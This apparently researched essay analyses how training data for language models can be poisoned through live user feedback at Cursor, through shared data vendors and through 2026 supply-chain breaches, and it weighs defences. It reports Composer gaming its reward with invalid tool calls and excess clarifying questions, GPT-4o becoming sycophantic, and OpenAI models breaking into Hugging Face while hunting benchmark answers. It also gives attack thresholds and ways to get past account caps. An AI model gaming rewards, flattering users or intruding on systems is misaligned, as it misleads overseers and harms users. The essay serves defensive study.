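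Ten percent is a very large share for one person on a popular service. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, and Cursor took up to two hours to release a version and collect data for the next. A two-hour cycle would include about 33 million requests, so an attacker would have to make 3.3 million to reach 10%. Each of 1,000 accounts would need to send one about every two seconds. A script could do this, since Tab runs whenever a user types a character, but 1,000 accounts that never stop typing would be conspicuous. The attacker would also get a reward only when Tab showed a suggestion.

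Attackers may not need to reach 10%. In the multiple-choice test on financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, or about 1%, still led the model to choose the false option 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, which agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for fine-tuning. Some earlier attacks on human feedback also needed as little as 1%, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), but those attackers generally had more control over the responses.

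The 1% result applies only to one kind of content and to forced-choice questions. Nobody has shown that 100 ratings from ordinary accounts can make a model state a false claim on its own, and the weak effect on open-ended answers suggests that this would take thousands. For insecure code, 200 examples were enough when they made up 10% of the data, but the team does not report how well they work when mixed with far more clean feedback. OpenAI let each InstructGPT customer contribute up to 200 prompts, and the same cap on rated conversations could let one account supply all 200 examples.

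Services can also train on only a sample of what they collect. If a developer uses a random 1% of rated conversations, an attacker who wants 200 in the training set has to submit about 20,000.

The type of clean feedback also matters. In the experiment, it came from a general dataset in which presumably few examples mentioned the planted headlines. On a live service, thousands of people might ask about the same stock index and reject a false answer. But almost nobody will ask about an obscure software package, so honest users would do less to correct a false claim about it.

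### A coding model that changes every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor extended live training from Tab to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, and updates all the model's parameters. Cursor then runs the new version through its own tests, including a set of coding tasks called CursorBench, and releases it if the results show no significant decline. The process takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day.

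In tests comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

Composer learns from live feedback in addition to its main training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, where no outside user supplies the rewards. A hostile user would therefore be trying to alter a model that has already learned good habits from many other tasks. The insecure-code result suggests that this earlier training may not help much against a bad habit that the model also knows.

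Jackson and colleagues found two errors in their rewards. One involved Composer's calls to tools, such as those for reading a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other error was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, with no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often sensible, but nothing in the reward limited how often the model did it, and the share of responses with edits started to fall. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

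Nobody planted these errors, but they show that a live model can learn to exploit a gap in the reward before its developer finds it. Monitoring caught the change because Cursor was already tracking how often Composer edited code, and that rate shifted across all users. An attacker who made the model prefer one insecure setting in one library would not change the overall editing rate.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people who need working code will react badly to a model that only appears to help. This argument is good when applied to broken tool calls but weaker for insecure code that runs properly, since many users would accept the code and their honest approval would add to the attacker's.

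### What speed gives each side

A five-hour cycle lets an attacker experiment by submitting feedback in the morning, checking by evening whether the model has changed, and adjusting. With a release every few months, the attacker would learn much less from each attempt. The short cycle also helps the developer, who can replace a bad version within hours rather than waiting for the next major release.

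Small changes could go unnoticed if the developer compares each version only with the one before. Suppose an attack makes insecure code half a percentage point more common in each cycle, which is too small a change to count as significant. After 30 cycles, or just over six days, the increase is 15 points. A comparison with a fixed version from the previous month would reveal it, as long as the tests include the kind of code the attack affects.

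CursorBench may not include it, because Cursor's engineers build the benchmark from their own coding sessions. The tasks are therefore realistic but limited to the work those engineers do and the software they use. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* also disclosed that an old copy of the company's code had accidentally entered that model's training data and given the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor has removed the code from the training data for future models, but the accident shows that a developer can lose track of what it trains on even without an attacker.

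Cursor and SpaceX also used Cursor's user data to train Grok 4.5, released in July 2026. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them records of developers working with agents. These records contain code and messages that users wrote, so a user may be able to contribute text as well as ratings. If Cursor found an attack on Composer, reverting the model to an earlier version would not remove the poisoned sessions from the stored data used to train other models.

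SpaceX bought Cursor in August, according to *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026), and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the name change on November 30. In early December, Cursor's *Composer* page still offered Composer 2.5 and listed the account of live training, but it did not give the current length of the training cycle.

Cursor has also considered tailoring Composer to particular organisations, which would mean each model learned from far fewer people. In a company with 50 equally active programmers, each would supply 2% of the feedback, twice the share in the most diluted test by Hillel and colleagues. A malicious employee would have more influence over the company's model than over a shared one, but the damage would be limited to that company if Cursor kept each company's feedback separate.

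### When honest ratings made ChatGPT worse

User ratings contributed to a bad update in April 2025, when a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

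OpenAI presented this as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said more generally that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Having many users gave no protection here, because averaging their ratings cancels out individual quirks but preserves a preference that many of them share. An attacker would have to fake such a preference with many accounts, or find a behaviour that honest users already like and push it further. A small group of raters could also have a large effect if the developer weighted their ratings heavily and nothing else in training opposed them.

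Most of OpenAI's checks before release wrongly favored going ahead. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. Cursor's measures have a similar weakness. If an attacker uses multiple accounts to keep insecure edits in their code and never complains, Cursor's new version may look better in a comparison between users.

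OpenAI recognised the problem quickly once the update was public. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The altered model still reached ChatGPT's users in those few days, even though everyone could see the behaviour in ordinary conversations about any subject. A planted preference that affected only one code library would draw far fewer complaints.

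### Limiting what each account can contribute

A cap on the number of rated conversations accepted from each account makes an attacker use more accounts. If an attack needs 200 rated conversations and the cap is five, the attacker needs 40 accounts. The developer could also set a lower cap for each topic within an account, because an attacker has to concentrate on the target while most honest users ask about many things.

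Per-account caps work only if accounts are hard to obtain. An attacker can easily open many accounts on a service that requires only an email address, and the black market in verified Outlier accounts shows that identity checks don't always stop buyers. A developer could ignore ratings from new accounts, or look for groups of accounts that repeatedly approve the same unusual behaviour. Neither Cursor nor OpenAI mentions a per-account cap in its description of live feedback, and no experiment has measured how well such a cap would work against this attack.

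Some of the prompts that Hillel and colleagues used would be fairly easy to filter. The prompts that planted false facts contained the sentence the model was meant to repeat, so a developer could exclude ratings of answers taken mostly from the user's prompt. This filter would remove some honest data, such as requests to correct a paragraph. It would also miss the insecure-code attack, because those prompts named only the unsafe setting and the model wrote the rest of the code.

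For coding tools, a fixed security check could protect against known flaws. If a program penalises every suggestion that switches off a connection's security, approval from many users can't outweigh the penalty unless the developer gives that approval more weight. The check only covers flaws the developer knows about in advance, so it would not stop an attacker from teaching the tool to prefer the attacker's safe but overpriced product.

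### Larger batches and slower releases

Jackson and colleagues use large batches because signals from live users are noisy. Large batches also limit the influence of each poisoned example. In a batch of 100,000 interactions, 100 poisoned ones account for 0.1% of the average update.

However, the attacker can submit more poisoned feedback in the next batch. Hillel and colleagues suspect that clean feedback on unrelated subjects does little to reverse what a model learns from poisoned feedback. If they are right, a larger batch makes each step of the attack smaller but doesn't undo the earlier steps, so an attacker who submits 100 examples in every cycle could still make progress.

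A delay gives the developer time to look for this kind of drift. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and block releases over behavioural problems even when user metrics looked good. A delay also makes the attacker wait longer to find out what worked.

Cursor's training method works best when feedback concerns the same version of the model that the developer is updating. If Cursor delays releases while training continues, users keep reacting to an old version, and their reactions become a poorer guide to what the new version should do. Jackson and colleagues say that training on such data would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. One compromise would be to release each new version to a small group first, while trusted testers check it on tasks that outside users cannot influence.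 A delay without better tests would achieve little, since a version that looks normal at first will probably still look normal a few days later.

### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do while a model learns from a stream of data. Such a guarantee is more reassuring than a list of failed attacks. Most earlier guarantees assumed that the attacker poisons a dataset once, before training. This one covers an attacker who sees every update and can choose the next poisoned item in response, which someone with an account on a frequently updated service could partly do.

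One of their examples is a program that estimates an average from incoming values. After each value z, it changes its estimate θ to

new θ = (1 − η − ησ)θ + ηz.

The learning rate η sets how far one value moves the estimate, and σ sets how strongly the program pulls the estimate back towards zero. In the long run, the estimate settles around the average of the incoming values divided by 1 + σ.

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, honest ratings average 0.6, and an attacker supplies 1% of all ratings, always giving a 1. The average rises to 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.604, so with σ at zero the attacker moves the estimate by 0.004. With σ at 0.25, the attacker moves it by only 0.0032, but the estimate without any attack falls from 0.6 to 0.48. A stronger defence therefore makes the program less accurate when nobody attacks it. Bose and colleagues use their limits to choose a balance between resistance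 to attack and accuracy, and also consider adding random noise as a defence.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker's share of the data stays fixed and that each poisoned item falls within known bounds, as a rating between 0 and 1 does. A large service may not meet these assumptions. The limit applies to average damage over a long period, so a brief attack could do more harm while it lasted. Bose and colleagues calculate limits only for averages and for simple classifiers that sort items into two groups, leaving more complex models to future work. Nobody can yet calculate such a limit for a chatbot with billions of parameters. The developer would also need to know what share of its feedback an attacker can supply, and the attacker can raise that share by opening more accounts.

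## Whether a few data vendors concentrate the risk

Competing developers buy data from many of the same vendors, so someone who controls one vendor may be able to poison the training data of several developers at once, whereas a dishonest user can corrupt only the products they use. Sharing vendors doesn't necessarily make an attack more likely.

### Who sells to whom

The best public figures are for Mercor. In July 2026 The Information reported, citing a financial document, that Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises the report and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab as customers. Mercor's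 main competitors include Scale AI, Surge and Handshake.

Market shares are hard to work out, because most vendors are private companies and developers don't publish what they pay each one. For a sense of scale, Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, as reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Mercor alone received about $560 million from model developers in six months.

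Mercor is looking for more customers in Asia, including Chinese developers, and plans to open an office there in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of two competitors, Scale AI and Micro1, have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denies that these sales help anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Either way, American and Chinese labs may already depend on the same vendor's staff and computers.

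Large vendors keep their position partly because they can find workers quickly. One founder told Barber and Denain that their main advantage is that "they have the guys". Many small startups also build environments, but larger companies have begun to buy these startups. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which Mercor's chief executive had already backed, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). After a takeover like this, an intruder who gets into the parent company may be able to reach the startup's environments too.

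Some developers have a stake in a data vendor. Meta invested in Scale AI in 2025, and the 虎嗅网 article *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent were in talks to invest in UniPat, a vendor less than a year old. A competitor that buys from such a vendor buys from a company its rival partly owns. Sabotage seems unlikely because it would ruin the vendor if customers found out, but the rival's stake gives those customers another reason to check the data they buy.

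### The same environment at several labs

A vendor can sell an environment to one customer or to several. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much, which makes shared environments the cheaper default.

It is unclear how many labs typically share an environment. A vendor that grants exclusivity gives up its other sales, so the price difference could mean it would otherwise expect four or five buyers. But labs may also be paying extra for secrecy, and most of the startups that Kourabi and Patel counted have at most three main customers.

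If someone plants a flaw in a non-exclusive environment, every buyer receives it. Paying for exclusivity prevents that, but an intruder with write access to the vendor's systems could still alter each customer's files separately, or only one customer's. Altering only one customer's files matters to a government that wants to damage a foreign competitor without harming its own country's labs, which may be buying the same environments.

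### Five labs and four vendors

A simple calculation shows what sharing changes. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose there are five labs, each with four vendors, and each vendor has a 2% chance per year of a compromise serious enough to poison what it sells. Assume that the vendors' chances are independent and that a compromised vendor passes the poison to all its customers. A lab escapes only if all four of its vendors do, so the chance that poison reaches a particular lab is

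1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%.

If no two labs share a vendor, there are 20 vendors. The chance that poison reaches at least one lab is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

The chance that poison reaches all five labs in the same year is 0.078^5, or about three in a million. If the labs all use the same four vendors, poison that reaches one lab reaches every lab, so the chance of it reaching at least one lab and the chance of it reaching all five are both 7.8%.

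The expected number of affected labs is 5 × 0.078 ≈ 0.39 a year, whether the labs use separate vendors or shared ones. Over a century, separate vendors would lead to about 33 years in which at least one lab was affected, usually only one, while shared vendors would lead to about eight such years, with all five labs affected each time.

Real labs probably fall between these extremes, since they share some vendors and not others. Poisoning five labs at once may be worse than poisoning five in different years if it leaves people without a clean model to use. When only one lab's model has a backdoor, its customers can switch to another lab's, and the lab can use a competitor's model to review its own model's work. Neither option helps if all the labs trained their models on the same poisoned tasks.

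### Bigger targets with better locks

The calculation gives every vendor the same 2%, which is unrealistic. A vendor with five large customers is a more valuable target than a vendor with one, so it probably attracts more attackers, but it can also afford a larger security team. The table varies the odds for the shared vendors.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of compromise per vendor | Chance that poison reaches at least one lab | Chance that it reaches all five | Expected number of labs affected |
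|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate vendors | 2% | 33% | 0.0003% | 0.39 |
| 4 shared vendors | 1% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.20 |
| 4 shared vendors | 2% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.39 |
| 4 shared vendors | 4% | 15% | 15% | 0.75 |
| 4 shared vendors | 9.6% | 33% | 33% | 1.66 |

Sharing a vendor halves the expected number of affected labs if better security halves the odds of a compromise, but nearly doubles it if extra attackers double those odds. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger for data vendors, so the calculation doesn't show whether concentration raises the expected damage.

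The effect of sharing vendors is clearer in the worst case, where poisoned data reaches all five labs. Even if each shared vendor had only a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of poison at all five labs would be about 0.4%, more than a thousand times the figure for separate vendors. Better security at a shared vendor reduces the chance of a joint failure, but is very unlikely to make it as low as it would be with separate vendors.

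### When more vendors make things worse

A lab might respond by buying from more vendors. If it splits 12,000 tasks evenly, going from four vendors to twelve cuts each vendor's share from 3,000 tasks to 1,000. But if each vendor independently has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 7.8% to 21.5%.

Whether the smaller share per vendor makes up for this depends on the attack. Guo and colleagues needed only 200 poisoned prompts to plant a backdoor, and adding clean data barely reduced its effect. A vendor with 1,000 tasks could supply all 200, so the lab that spreads its purchases almost triples its risk of a successful attack. For attacks that depend on the poisoned share, such as Phantom Transfer, spreading purchases helps, because one hostile vendor controls 8% of the tasks instead of 25%.

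### What the vendors themselves depend on

Separate vendors may not be independent. Suppose all 20 vendors in the example use the same piece of software, and each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker uses it to get into all of them. The chance that poisoned data reaches all five labs then rises from three in a million to about 1%. A developer who looks only at the list of company names would miss most of that risk.

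A teacher model can be this kind of hidden connection. Suppose a developer buys equal amounts of data from four vendors, and workers at all four secretly use the same chatbot for 40% of their items. The chatbot would have written 40% of the purchased data, while each vendor supplied 25%. Since a teacher can pass a preference to its students through ordinary-looking answers, whoever controls the chatbot could have more influence than any single vendor. 虎嗅网 reports claims that some sellers in China get experts to put their names on synthetic data, which would hide the connection from the buyer.

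Different developers also use the same companies to host their data and run their training. Fireworks AI, which runs and customises open models for other companies, has over 10,000 customers, including Cursor, the productivity software company Notion and the legal technology firm Harvey, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A training run may read only the copy of the data held by the hosting company, even though that company didn't write the data.

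Shared suppliers can also spread honest mistakes. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations in 2026 during security tests with the same company, Irregular, and the labs blamed a misconfiguration.

### Mercor and the LiteLLM update

The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services and is typically downloaded millions of times a day. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in the library that collected passwords and access keys. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

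The attackers took over a maintainer's credentials and published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were online for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). If LiteLLM had three million downloads a day, about 83,000 would occur in 40 minutes, though not all of them would fetch the newest version. Many downloads are automatic, so a company can install a malicious update without anyone deciding to.

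Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples it published seemed to contain workplace chat messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor confirmed the breach but not the group's claims. According to unconfirmed reports, the stolen material might include some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

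Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and other labs reviewed their relationships with the company. Meta's pause was reportedly still in place in July.

The reports above describe theft. Neither Nolan nor TechRepublic reports that anyone altered training data, and neither mentions a check that ruled it out. The malicious code collected credentials, and some credentials at a data vendor presumably let their holder edit tasks as well as read them. OpenAI reportedly investigated whether outsiders had seen its data. A lab worried about poisoning would also need to know whether the tasks it received after the break-in were the ones Mercor's contractors wrote.

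### Fireworks, and the trail that led to Cursor

Fireworks had two breaches in October 2026. On October 6 it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to reach secrets, such as access keys, that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. In the second breach, intruders broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and on October 24 they used it to reach those machines and run their own program (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). The second breach therefore exposed Fireworks' customers through their supplier's supplier, which few of them are likely to have vetted.

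Fireworks reported more extensive damage over time. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), its first notice said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets or training data. A month later it reported that the intruders had reached datasets and unfinished models for a limited number of accounts. Notion had a similar experience on a smaller scale. On November 2 Fireworks told Notion that the intruders had accessed some data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later it said that customer data might be involved. The final dataset included chat transcripts (Notion, 2026). A company's early statement that it has found no evidence of access to customer data is therefore weak reassurance.

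These notices contain no report of intruders changing a dataset or a model. Fireworks linked its breaches to criminals who steal access to AI models and resell it. Such criminals have little reason to poison anything, since they make money only while the service works normally. But running a program on a research machine requires more control than copying a file, and Fireworks has not said what else that control would have allowed. Its response at least reduced the opportunity for poisoning. The company temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves and moved some training jobs to a more isolated system, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*.

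Cursor's part of the story is the closest any of these breaches came to post-training data. News reports said that attackers had reached recordings of Cursor's coding agents at work and had tampered with a software extension. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* confirms both, but the two events were several steps apart:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of agent recordings, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was allowed to use for training. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker copied data from the store.
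2. A small number of the recordings contained other people's access keys, which nobody had removed. The attacker used them to get into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff use.
3. Those tools led to archived source code, customer support messages and more credentials.
4. With one of these credentials, the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that supplied Cursor's extension marketplace.

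The altered copies were available for about 11 hours on October 29, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) describes what the copies installed as an attempted backdoor, in the older sense of a hidden way into the user's computer, not a behaviour trained into a model.

The attacker could not have poisoned the agent recordings in the first step, because the key gave only read access to the store. Cursor also says the attacker never reached its production systems or the separate system it uses to release its app. So the attacker read training data and altered software, but there is no sign that they altered training data.

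The sequence still shows how read access can turn into write access. Agent recordings are especially risky to share because they can include anything a user gives the agent, including passwords. Cursor says the recordings exposed the keys of fewer than 0.01% of its customers, but that was enough to make write access possible.

The altered extension could also have given the attacker a less direct way to poison training data. Cursor trains on how people respond to its models, and an attacker who controls a programmer's computer could accept insecure suggestions through that person's account. With up to 5,000 established accounts, the attacker could avoid most of the limits a developer might place on new or suspicious ones. Nobody has reported that the attacker tried this.

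Notion and the taxi company Uber also traced incidents to Fireworks. According to David, Uber says that an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data and that its alerts never went off. David adds that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three incidents. Poisoning could be just as hard to detect, because an intruder who edits a dataset through a vendor's own account may look like the vendor doing routine work.

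### Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts public models and datasets, reported an intrusion that started with a dataset. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, which let it run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an evaluation, and Fortune (2026) reports that the models were looking for answers to a benchmark.

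A malicious dataset like this one differs from a poisoned one because it attacked the computer that opened it, and would have done so even if nobody trained on its contents. Such an attack can also lead to poisoning, because code that runs on a data-processing machine may be able to rewrite other datasets that pass through it. A lab takes this risk when it opens a vendor's files on the machine that prepares its training data.

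Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the only notice from these breaches that directly addresses tampering with datasets. The company says it found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users share), and that it checked its published software packages. It also says the intruder accessed some internal datasets, but doesn't say whether they were altered. The company published the notice within days of the intrusion, while it was still assessing the effects on partners and customers.

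A change to a popular public dataset would reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards. Developers could detect the change with a checksum only if they had saved one beforehand.

| Breach | What the intruders read or copied | What they altered or ran | Tampering with training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, March 2026 | Up to four terabytes, by the hackers' own account | Nothing reported at Mercor | None reported, and no public check that rules it out |
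| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Some internal datasets and credentials | Their own code on internal machines | No evidence of it in public datasets; no statement on internal ones |
| Fireworks, October 2026 | Secrets, billing records, datasets and unfinished models | A program on research machines | None reported |
| Cursor, October 2026 | Agent recordings, archived code and support messages | A software extension | None reported; the store of recordings was read-only |

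### What the breaches say about the odds

The illustrative 2% can't be replaced with a figure from these cases, because there is no agreed list of suppliers to count. Intruders got into three suppliers in 2026: Mercor, Fireworks and Hugging Face. If the industry had only ten such suppliers and each had a 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of three or more breaches would be under 0.1%, so 2% would clearly be too low. With 100 suppliers, the chance would be about one in three, and 2% would look reasonable.

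The 2% also covered only breaches that gave an attacker enough control to poison what the vendor sells. None of the three is known to have gone that far, but this is only mildly reassuring because theft is much easier to discover than poisoning. Thieves often announce what they took to get a ransom, and laws commonly require companies to tell people whose personal data has leaked. A poisoner wants nobody to notice, and a vendor that found a few altered tasks could quietly replace them.

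Stolen data can also make a later attack more effective. An attacker who has read a developer's prompts knows which topics to target when poisoning a teacher model. Someone with copies of a vendor's graders could test and revise a harmful task until it passes every check. If Mercor's customers did lose datasets and project details, the main effect on their exposure may come from later attacks that use this information.

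### The case for fewer suppliers

The best argument for concentration is that several customers inspect the same vendor. In the example with five labs, suppose each lab spends 30 days a year auditing each of its vendors. A vendor shared by all five then gets 150 days of auditing instead of 30, with no increase in the labs' total auditing time. If the extra auditing halves the chance of a compromise, the expected number of affected labs falls from 0.39 to 0.20.

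When several labs test the same product, at least one of them is also more likely to detect poisoning. Suppose a vendor sells a poisoned environment to five labs, and each lab's checks independently have a 50% chance of detecting it. An exclusive buyer would miss it half the time, but the chance that at least one of five buyers detects it is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. The chance that all five train on it is about 3%, even if they don't communicate. If a lab that detects the poisoning warns the vendor, the other labs can remove the environment too.

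Neither benefit is certain, because both depend on how labs behave. Competitors have reasons to keep their training methods secret, and a lab that drops a bad environment may not explain why. Labs' checks may also miss the same problems, in which case five inspections would catch little more than one would.

虎嗅网 describes Chinese developers testing purchased datasets by training models with and without them, and blacklisting suppliers whose data is messy. This is a good way to judge whether a dataset is worth its price, but a poor way to detect poisoning, because poisoned data can also improve a model's ordinary performance, as it did for the shop agent that Boisvert and colleagues trained.

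Large customers can also punish a careless vendor by pausing work, as Meta did, particularly if the vendor gets 91% of its revenue from model developers. But the pause doesn't seem to have hurt Mercor much. Its annualized revenue had reached $2 billion by June, and in July it was seeking investment at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation the previous October. Demand for training data was apparently strong enough to make up for one lost customer. A lab that relies on a vendor for hard-to-find experts may also be reluctant to leave.

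### Moving the work in-house

As labs do more of this work themselves, they share fewer vendors. Suppose each of the five labs replaces the same shared vendor, one of four, with its own team, and each vendor and team has a 2% chance of being compromised. The chance that poison reaches all five labs falls from 7.8% to 5.9%, while the chance that it reaches at least one rises from 7.8% to 14.9%. The expected number of poisoned labs stays at 0.39.

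The expected number falls only if the lab's own team is safer than the vendor it replaces. It might be, because the lab can record who wrote each task, keep the files on its own systems and check them without asking a supplier for access. A large lab also has more to lose from a poisoned model than a vendor does, and probably more money to spend on security. But staff who both write tasks and know how the lab filters them could do more damage than an outside contractor who knows only the task.

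In-house teams would also keep many of the same dependencies. If they had installed the malicious LiteLLM update, they would have been as exposed as Mercor was. They may also hire from the same pool of experts, ask the same few chatbots for help and start from the same public datasets. A lab that wants to avoid sharing its competitors' failures would have to examine all of these dependencies. Some, such as open-source software, are much harder to replace than a vendor, whose tasks a lab can write itself within months.
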